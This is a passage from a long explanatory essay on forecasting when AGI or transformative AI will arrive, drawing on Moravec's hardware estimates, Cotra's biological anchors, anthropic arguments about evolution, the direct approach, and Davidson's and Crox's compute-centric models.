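NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which would run at 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 7,000 times the top of the range, and equal to 700,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Two such sites would exceed even the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was very probably more than enough. Speeds with 16-bit numbers are about a quarter as high, which changes the comparison little.

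These are the manufacturer's peak speeds, and a real program would run slower. A computer also needs enough memory and must move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith assumes that both conditions are met. Still, the margin is so large that today's largest computers are too slow only under estimates that require a very detailed simulation of the brain.

### What a fast enough computer leaves out

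Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast was right, and if anything conservative. By the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than 10^13 operations a second, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers costing about six million dollars. (*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue with Moravec, puts this milestone too late, in 2008.) Nobody built AGI on these machines. By 2020 Fugaku had passed even the top of Carlsmith's range, and it didn't produce AGI either. So if the brain's speed is anywhere in that range, AGI does not arrive as soon as some computer matches it. Moravec himself expected AGI only once such machines were cheap, and his date for that, 2030, hasn't come yet.

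The fast computers lacked a program. The nematode worm *C. elegans* shows how hard one can be to write, even for a very small nervous system. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986. Simulating every neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would take less than 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one modern chip can perform. Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers knew too little about what the neurons do.

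Learning can replace some of that knowledge, but it requires computation of its own. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. In 1998 Moravec expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning once and then copy the results into every robot. But he based his forecast date on the speed of the robot's own computer and did not estimate how long the factory computers would have to run.

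### Does cheap computation bring the methods with it?

Moravec answered the objection about software by arguing that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI", meaning that researchers find the methods once they have machines fast enough to try them on. His main evidence was that AI made poor progress between 1960 and 1990, while the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions a second. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful in that period, but AI researchers could afford only smaller and smaller ones. After 1990 their computers doubled in power every year, and robots that had been unable to cross a room reliably began to drive across the country.

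He also explained that on slow computers, the best programs were carefully written by hand. As computers got faster, programs that learned from examples overtook them, because they had more adjustable parts than any programmer could set. Programs for reading printed text made this change as ordinary computers went from 10 million to 100 million instructions a second.

Hanson, an economist, doubted that the evidence was representative. Chess, vision and speech had improved with faster computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computer speed limited progress there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help with those. Hanson added that if computing power determines how fast AI advances, the best policy would, oddly, be to dismiss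 most researchers and give their computers to the rest.

Moravec worked through that suggestion with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a computer that runs 10^8 instructions a second, AGI needs 10^14, and the price of computation halves every year. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, so their machines will be fast enough in year 20. If the whole computer budget went to only ten of them, each would have a machine a hundred times as powerful, which could be fast enough by year 14. But Moravec thought that ten people could not get through enough trial and error by then, since many discoveries depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was unfinished because it left out how many trials AGI needs, what each one costs, and how their number depends on people and machines.

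That criticism is hard to answer. Moravec's only figure for the number of trials came from evolution, which he estimated had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments". This suggests that trial and error can work, but each of those experiments was an animal living its life, and engineers can run far fewer. He assumed that people learn much more from each attempt than natural selection does. They probably do, but he had no good way to estimate how much more.

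McCarthy had made a more basic objection in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas AI researchers then had would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, though he thought the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted. A single Rubin chip now gives far more than a billion times what Moravec's laboratory had, but its programs use methods developed since then, so nobody has tested the old ideas alone with that much processing power.

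Later developments support Moravec's view more than McCarthy's belief that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. The language models that won Turing's imitation game learned from examples, using far more computation than anyone had in 1976, and Moravec had expected faster computers to favour learning. Faster computers clearly helped researchers find and improve such methods, but it is difficult to say how much, because the number of researchers, their funding and the supply of data grew at the same time.

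But if Moravec is right about this, the brain's speed matters much less for predicting the date. Researchers who search by trial and error may succeed before their computers reach 10^14 operations a second, if they find a design that needs less computation than the brain's, or much later, if they need a great many trials that each take a lot of computation. Moravec seems to have allowed for some of this. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers running 100 trillion instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he thought such computers would be cheap. His calculation from the retina doesn't explain why the gap should be twenty years rather than five or fifty.

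## How much computation training would take, judged from biology

A newborn already has nearly all the neurons of an adult, but it has to learn before it can do an adult's job, and its brain uses computation throughout that learning. An artificial neural network, a program made of many simple adjustable units, also has to learn before it is useful. Training compute is the total computation this learning takes, so a forecaster who wants to estimate it from biology needs a total for the brain as well as the brain's speed.

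Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy like Carlsmith's report, takes several such totals from biology. It is about transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra has in mind a single model that could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. Such a model might automate only the hardest parts of science and engineering, so it needn't be an AGI. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out the details. She started from six biological anchors, which are quantities in biology on which an estimate can be based, and gave each a probability.

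### A human lifetime

The simplest of these totals is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain's speed, the same central figure as Carlsmith's, and about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is only about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. It would cost $10 million at the price Cotra uses for 2020, 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

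She thinks an AI would probably need more than this, and puts the median at a thousand times the lifetime figure, or 10^27 FLOP. She calls the factor of a thousand somewhat arbitrary, but gives several reasons for choosing a large one. AI systems need far more experience to learn than people do. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on about ten thousand lifetimes of play. Evolution may also have given babies useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a blank network lacks. When her adviser Paul Christiano briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts, he found that the human ones tend to cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much to manufacture.

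Cotra then corrected the estimate, reasoning that if about 10^24 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have spent the money already, because the profits would be enormous. She ruled out values below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, which raised the median to about 10^28. This argument depends on companies having had good foresight in 2020, when nobody had much experience of what very large models could do. Even after the correction, she thought the lifetime anchor was unlikely to be right and gave it a probability of 5 per cent.

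### A network the size of a brain

Cotra put 65 per cent of her probability on a different approach. She imagined a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain but designed like the networks of 2020, and worked out how much experience it would need:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. P is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of samples it has to learn from, and H is the length of each sample in seconds. The seconds are subjective, so one second is the amount of reading or playing a person gets through in that time, however fast the computer runs.

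Cotra sets F at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects human designs to be less efficient than evolution's. She then works out P from F. Each parameter in a typical network takes part in 1 to 100 operations per output. People speak two or three words a second and react in about a quarter of a second, so a model working at a human pace would produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra settles on about 30, and dividing 10^16 by 30 gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is within the range of estimates for the number of synapses in a brain.

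The number of samples comes from experience with existing networks, which need more data as they get larger. In one of her worked examples Cotra uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. With those values the brain-sized network needs

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 samples

and if each sample lasts one second, training takes

10^16 × 1 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP

This is 6.5 million times the computation of a human lifetime. A factor of ten comes from the less efficient design. The remaining factor of 650,000 comes from experience, since the network gets 6.5 × 10^14 seconds and a person gets 10^9. Anyone who prefers the lifetime anchor has to believe that researchers can make a machine learn about as much from each second as a child does, or that a much smaller network would be enough.

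In the formula, a larger network also needs more computation per sample and more samples. Making the network ten times larger multiplies the total computation by 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63.

### Horizon length

The calculation above used a horizon length, H, of one second. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes H as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A prediction of the next word in a text can be checked immediately, so the horizon for that task is about a second. When a model is learning to run a company, it might take years to see whether a decision was good, and the computer has to run the model through all those subjective years to get one sample. A year contains about thirty million seconds, so training with a horizon of a year takes about thirty million times as much computation as training with a horizon of one second.

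Cotra thought that anything from a second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into three bands and treated each as a separate anchor:

- Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The median requirement is 10^31 FLOP.
- Medium horizons run from there to about twelve days, with a median of nearly nine hours. The median requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP.
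- Long horizons run from there to 32 years, with a median of about a year. The median requirement is 10^38 FLOP.

Multiplying single central values, as above, gives somewhat higher totals than Cotra's, for instance 2 × 10^32 FLOP for a horizon of 32 seconds. Cotra instead combined whole probability distributions, which spread over many orders of magnitude.

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how poorly AI systems learned in 2020. GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch of examples, and after decades of use it still needed almost as much data as before. Cotra therefore expected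 researchers to use it to find a model that has its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done the same with animals, and it selected for the ability to learn over a generation, which lasted months or years. If researchers need that long to tell which of two models learns better, H is also months or years.

She tried the formula on a smaller case, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People take hours to get good at a new game, so she set the horizon at one hour, and assumed a network of 3 × 10^9 parameters, smaller than a mouse's brain but larger than a bee's:

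10^11 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

(The report prints 10^11 where the number of parameters should be, but its answer matches 3 × 10^9.) That would have cost $200 million in 2020, which would explain why nobody had done it.

Cotra also lists ways that training with shorter horizons could be enough. People can reward a model immediately for behaviour that will be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. Researchers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones, as the rules of addition carry over from small numbers to large ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 won with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

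If training mixes short and long tasks, H is an average, and a few long tasks can dominate it. Cotra's model has ten horizon lengths, each ten times the one before, from one second to 32 years. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. If the share is 80 per cent, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20 per cent, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Some researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next would take nearly all the computation, and that a model could then learn long tasks with little extra training. Others thought long tasks would take most of it. She gave a probability of 20 per cent to short horizons, 30 per cent to medium ones and 15 per cent to long ones.

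Later research gives the formula some support but casts doubt on its practical use. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports experiments with models that learn by trial and error, in video games and in an artificial task with an adjustable horizon. The computation needed still grew as a power of the model's size, with an exponent similar to the usual one, and the multiplier did vary a great deal between tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length can't yield a practical estimate for transformative AI. Horizon length is hard to measure accurately, and researchers can save computation in ways the formula ignores, such as training a model on easy tasks before harder ones.

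### The genome

A person inherits much less information than a brain holds. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes, or 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, while the network above has 3 × 10^14 parameters. Evolution searched among these compact genomes, each of which can grow a large brain. Cotra's genome anchor keeps F at 10^16 and assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but sets P at the number of bytes in the genome. A model with far fewer parameters needs far fewer samples, so the median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP despite the long horizon.

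She doubted that anyone could soon design such a network. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations a second, and researchers would probably need to understand how the genome builds a brain, or invent something equally good. She found a looser reading more plausible, in which the network is an ordinary one and the genome only indicates how much of its training has to be long-horizon. But on either reading, training a model to learn video games quickly should have cost less than $3 million in 2020, and nobody had done it. She gave this anchor a weight of 10 per cent.

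### All of evolution

The most expensive anchor is the computation in every animal's nervous system since the first neurons appeared. Cotra estimates that this was about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For most of that time our ancestors were probably tiny, so she takes the nematode worm as typical. She assumes 10^21 animals alive at any moment, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

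Cotra counts the whole population because natural selection needed large numbers of animals to act on. The total depends heavily on guesses about worms. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt arrived at an upper limit of 2 × 10^40, a fifth of Cotra's figure, but said that some of the inputs were uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

These are all of Cotra's anchors, from cheapest to most expensive:

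| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

The probabilities in later summaries don't always match the report. For example, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, swaps Cotra's figures for short and long horizons, giving 15 per cent for short and 20 per cent for long. Adding up the probabilities from the top of the table gives 35 per cent after the genome and 65 per cent after the medium horizon, so the median of her combined estimate is somewhere near 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP. The individual medians in the table span thirteen orders of magnitude.

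### Would a search at evolution's cost succeed?

Cotra thought it about 90 per cent likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, even with the methods of 2020. If evolution, a blind search, found human intelligence with that much computation, it seems that engineers with the same amount should find it too, at worst by copying the search. Cotra points out that they could do better by keeping populations smaller and testing directly for intelligence, whereas in nature a clever animal may die of bad luck. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation than Cotra's estimate assigns to one second of evolution. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky went further and argued, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the whole method mainly provides bounds.

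Shulman and Bostrom had already identified a gap in this reasoning in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one such planet in 10^1000, everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. The fact that it evolved here may therefore be little evidence of how hard that was.

The bound depends on how often a search succeeds. A search that takes 10^41 FLOP is one attempt, comparable to evolution on one planet. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, engineers should expect to need about 10^44 FLOP, and if one in 10^1000 succeeds, no achievable amount of computation would be enough.

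Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom work through two standard answers, which they illustrate with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

On one view, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then find a number from 1 to 10, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because you were certain to find such a number after heads and had only a 1 per cent chance after tails. Applied to evolution, this assumption supports the sceptic. All the observers who evolved come from successful planets, whether such planets are common or rare, so the bare fact that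 we evolved doesn't favour either possibility.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers like you. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your number, and equally likely afterward. On this view, intelligence is almost certainly not very hard to evolve, because if it were easy there would be 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that hardly any evidence from biology could outweigh a factor of that size, which is a reason to be suspicious of the assumption. It also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided we initially gave that any chance at all.

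Anyone who prefers the self-sampling assumption can still learn from biology, as long as the evidence isn't something every observer is bound to see. Every observer must have intelligent ancestors, but intelligence doesn't have to appear in other lineages. Yet octopuses, crows and elephants all learn complicated things and use tools, and our last common ancestor with octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. So getting from a very simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably doesn't take extraordinary luck. We can infer less about the steps before and after that. The common ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once, and perhaps some less visible feature that later made intelligence possible. No other species has reached the human level, though we might have prevented that by wiping out our closest relatives. And an octopus's brain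 may work in a way that evolution could never have developed into human-level intelligence.

The timing of our evolution is also evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose intelligence requires several hard steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that a planet usually becomes uninhabitable first. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is then proportional to t^n. By the estimates Shulman and Bostrom use, the Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years and had about 1.1 billion left when people appeared, so evolution took about four fifths of the available time. Among planets where intelligence evolves, it evolves this early on a fraction 0.8^n of them. That fraction is 21 per cent for seven hard steps, the same figure Hanson got from his own model, and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Our history is therefore very unlikely to contain hundreds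 of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

But this only limits the number of hard steps. Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only from the people who succeed, a lock that takes ten hours on average looks the same as one that takes a million years, because every success took less than an hour. One sufficiently hard step would therefore invalidate the bound. The physicist Brandon Carter even used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He saw no reason for the typical time intelligence takes to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared much earlier, so it is probably much longer, in which case most planets never evolve intelligence.

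Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. That seems right, though the difficulty of some evolutionary steps matters more than that of others. Engineers already have artificial neurons that learn, so it might not affect them much if the first biological neurons were very hard to evolve. It would affect them much more if the path from a worm to a crow was very hard, but the evidence on that is fairly encouraging.

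### The cost of the environment

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the computation done by nervous systems. Animals also evolved with bodies, food, predators and weather, and engineers repeating evolution's search would have to simulate some of this. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* objects that the report leaves out the computation this simulation would take. The omission is much harder to justify for the evolutionary anchor than for the lifetime and neural-network anchors, where a model might learn mostly from stored text or simple games.

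The omission could be large because the typical animal in the estimate is so simple. A worm's brain takes 10^4 FLOP/s. If simulating its body and the soil around it takes 10^7 FLOP/s, that is a thousand times as much as the brain, and the total rises to 10^44 FLOP. A simulation accurate down to the molecules would take vastly more.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. Engineers could use a simple artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning and gets harder in small steps. They could also skip anything unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think these savings might come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and know of no good way to choose among those figures.

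Their own estimate of evolution's computation also depends heavily on modelling choices. They estimated that 10^25 neurons were alive at any time over a billion years, about a tenth of them in insects, and that repeating this within a single year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. The low figure looks like a slip, since the least demanding neuron model they mention would give 10^34. Over a year, 10^34 FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's total, while 10^44 comes to 3 × 10^51. So 10^41 is a plausible guess at evolution's computation if simple models of neurons are good enough, but calling it an upper bound requires confidence that the savings in computation outweigh the added demands of simulating the environment, modelling neurons in more detail and making up for any luck evolution had.

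### Objections to the anchors and their weights

In his dialogue with an imaginary Moravec, Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. He thinks engineers will use computation so differently from brains and natural selection that the amount biology used is almost no help in estimating how much they will need. Cotra can answer that she doesn't expect engineers to imitate biology. She counts an anchor as right if any successful training run, whatever its design, uses an amount of computation in its range. Christiano's comparison also found that human-made machines tend to use ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts, which suggests that nature's performance is at least a rough guide to ours. However, the study was brief, and most of the machines in it do jobs that engineers already understood.

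Another complaint is that the formula for neural networks starts from a brain-sized model, so it can't show whether a much smaller one would be enough. Cotra thought that a model running on 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per second, trained on a very short horizon, was the most likely way for an estimate as low as the lifetime anchor's to be right. She gave it little weight because it would mean that human designers had done thousands of times better than evolution. That reasoning assumes that a transformative model has to do everything a brain does, but a model that only did research wouldn't need to control a body or keep it alive.

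Roodman (2021) questioned the division into separate hypotheses. Starting from the observation that a brain has only one lifetime to learn, he combined the number of synapses, their speed and a horizon length in a single framework. This framework accounts for several orders of magnitude of the disagreement between the anchors, but the result still depends on which anchor and parameter values one chooses.

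The simplest objection to the weights is that they are Cotra's intuitions, as she says herself. She put the chance that the long-horizon anchor or one needing less computation would be enough at 80 per cent, and could see how someone else might say one in three. The requirement would be 10^31 FLOP for someone sure of short horizons and 10^38, ten million times as much, for someone sure of long ones. Cotra replies that explicit weights at least let critics substitute their own. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that she usually turned out to be right where her contemporaries disputed her assumptions, but that her headline date was far too late.

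The most heavily weighted anchors also rely less on biology than their name suggests. Cotra took the speed of the brain from neuroscience, and the generation times of animals influenced her views on horizon length. But she took the ratio of computation to parameters, and the rule for how much data a network needs, from existing neural networks.

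## How much computation training would take, judged from existing AI systems

By 2023, forecasters could base their estimates on existing AI systems instead of biology. Companies had trained dozens of large language models. Outsiders could test many of them, and knew or could estimate how much computation most of them had taken to train. A forecaster could plot the models' ability against computation and extend the curve until it reached AGI. To do this, she would need a measure of ability that rises steadily with computation, and would have to decide what score counts as AGI. Forecasters have tried the length of text a model can write before a reader notices that an AI wrote it, the share of paid work that AI can do, and the length of the tasks it can finish.

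### How long a model can pass for a person

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long on average. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes next. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of models and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

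L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

A and B are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the formula also relates the loss to computation.

A lower loss doesn't obviously mean that a model can do anything useful. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) interpret the loss using a method they call the direct approach. The part of the loss above E is roughly how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. The judge knows the exact probabilities that both would assign to every token, and adds up the evidence until she is sure.

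Hoffmann's best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its loss is about 0.25 above E, in units of natural logarithms. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90 per cent sure needs odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. One time in ten the evidence will lead her to the wrong answer, so the average she accumulates in the right direction is 0.8 × 2.2, or about 1.8:

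1.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 7 tokens

An ideal judge would thus recognise Chinchilla's writing after about five words, or 7 tokens. People miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a "slowdown factor". Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a median of 53 for this factor, which gives about 370 tokens.

The model also needs a length at which passing for a person would make an AI transformative. Epoch AI's staff started from the scientific paper, which runs to about 5,600 tokens, on the reasoning that AI able to write papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably transform the economy. A poll among them gave a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000. That is 57 times as long as the 370 tokens for Chinchilla. With the exponents above, and with N and D in the best proportion, the excess loss falls as computation to the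 power 0.154. The requirement is then

57^(1/0.154) × 5.9 × 10^23 ≈ 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

Because of the exponent, a text ten times as long takes about three million times as much computation, or 6.5 orders of magnitude more. The exponent magnifies uncertainty about the inputs in the same way. Raising the slowdown factor from its 15th percentile, 10, to its 85th, 290, raises the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. The range for the length of text changes it by thirteen, the same as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Both ranges came from polls of Epoch AI's staff.

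Barnett and Besiroglu defend using these inputs on the grounds that people can measure them. The computation performed by prehistoric worms is harder to measure. They propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they are 90 per cent sure who wrote it. Comparing the result with an ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor. They also suggest applying the method to chess and Go and checking its answers against the computation that programs for those games took. They had done neither the experiment nor the check when they published, and they warned readers to treat the results cautiously.

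They present the requirement as an upper bound, because there may be an easier route to the same ability than imitation. If a judge can't distinguish a program's chess from a grandmaster's within 250 moves, longer than nearly any game, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. But a program can also play brilliantly in a style nobody would mistake for a person's. Epoch AI allows for an easier route by counting only five sevenths of the orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP, which lowers 10^35 to about 10^32. The fraction is another judgement. When a reader objected that Barnett was treating an upper bound as his overall view, he replied that his own estimate, after such an adjustment, centred on 10^32 FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude.

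Even the unadjusted figure is doubtful as a bound. A paper can convince an expert and still report something false. Barnett and Besiroglu try to rule this out by letting the judge use any tools and take as much time as she likes, so she could repeat the experiments. But a judge that careful would miss much less evidence than an ordinary reader, and her slowdown factor would be lower. With an ideal judge, the calculation above gives about 10^46 FLOP, more than Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. The 10^35 figure is a bound only if it is enough to fool a fairly inattentive expert.

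It also assumes that Hoffmann's formula holds for eleven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla. Epoch AI gives each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. If both exponents are 0.05 lower and Chinchilla's loss stays the same, the requirement rises by about two orders of magnitude.

The approach, combined with assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, gives a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. The first version, in May 2023, had a median of 2036. The median moved earlier mainly because Epoch AI revised the growth rates and added the adjustment for the upper bound. Epoch AI presents the output as an illustration of where trends lead, not as its staff's considered opinion.

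### What share of the work AI can do

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, Open Philanthropy, 2023) measures AI's ability by the share of all cognitive tasks it can perform, weighting each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. Davidson counts AI as able to perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. He defines AGI as AI that can perform practically all these tasks.

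Davidson's central estimate is that AI able to do all tasks would require 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. He estimates that AI needs about two orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from 1 to 20 per cent of tasks, and four more to go from 20 to 100 per cent, which puts the requirement at 10^32 FLOP for 20 per cent and 10^30 for 1 per cent. The 10^36 figure comes from the same kind of reasoning as Cotra's biological anchors, so the model in its original form takes its end point from biology. Davidson also used Cotra's probabilities when he compared his forecast with hers.

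Davidson gathered several pieces of evidence for the four orders of magnitude between 20 and 100 per cent, and they point to very different distances:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Having tried both, he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which is about five orders of magnitude.
- Among people, a brain 10 per cent larger goes with about 5 more IQ points. Stretching this relation to a brain ten times as large gives about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough. Depending on how training grows with size, that takes one or two orders of magnitude.
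- If a fifth of tasks need only a few seconds of thought per training example and the hardest need a month, the difference in horizon length alone adds more than five.
- Companies may find it so awkward to automate half a job that AI able to do the first fifth of all work would already be nearly able to do the rest. In that case the distance is shorter.

Davidson thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible. He assumes that AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms as it takes over more tasks. With his preferred inputs, his model gives full automation in about 2040. When he draws the inputs at random from their ranges, the median year for AGI is 2043.

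In 2025 another forecaster, Crox, updated the model with newer data. Crox raised the yearly growth in effective compute from Davidson's figure of about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's measurements. Crox also set a new starting point by assuming that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research. Those systems had taken about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and, on this assumption, were a little past the 1 per cent level. If full automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than the 1 per cent level, it needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a five-thousandth of Davidson's 10^36.

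The table shows what each change does to the date of full automation:

| Growth of effective compute | Requirement 10^36 FLOP | Requirement 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| About 12-fold a year | late 2034 | late 2028 |

The lower requirement brings the date forward by eight years if growth is slow but only six if it is fast, because each order of magnitude takes less time with faster growth.

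Crox's headline date is 2030, later than the bottom right-hand corner of the table. It is the average of three scenarios worked out separately in a spreadsheet:

| Scenario | AI research that 2024 systems could automate | Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | stays at the recent rate | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | slows modestly | 2027–28 |
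| Conservative | 1% | 8 | slows sharply | 2035 |

The long delay in the conservative scenario pulls the average towards 2030, and giving the three scenarios unequal probabilities would change it. As of October 2026, AI was still far from doing all the work people do, which leaves almost no time for the aggressive scenario to come true.

The weakest input is the 2.5 per cent. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that nobody has a straightforward way to measure the share of tasks AI can perform. Crox relied on indirect evidence. In tests at the end of 2024, for instance, AI systems matched human experts on AI research problems when both had about four hours, though people improved more with extra time. Prices provide another rough check. One per cent of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year is worth about $400 a month, and such a researcher would plausibly pay that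 much for AI tools. This makes 1 per cent believable but hardly distinguishes it from 3 per cent. Crox concedes that the true share could be 0.25 per cent or 15 per cent.

Davidson's original numbers implied that AI would not manage 1 per cent of tasks until 10^30 FLOP, but Crox estimates that it managed 2.5 per cent at 10^27. If Crox is right, all work may be easier to automate than Davidson thought, in which case the computation required for every share of tasks should fall by the same factor. Or only the easiest tasks may be easier, while the hardest still need 10^36 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude more. Crox takes the first, more optimistic view and keeps the distance at six orders of magnitude. Davidson's comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 gives this some support, since it concerns the distance rather than the end point. But a system's success at simple coding is weak evidence about how much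 computation AI would need to run a research programme. With the faster growth, the date is late 2028 on the optimistic view and late 2034 on the other.

In Davidson's interactive model, a shorter distance makes AGI arrive later if the end point stays fixed, because AI can do less work at any earlier stage and so contributes less to the research that speeds up its own development. Crox therefore lowered the end point along with the distance in the aggressive scenario.

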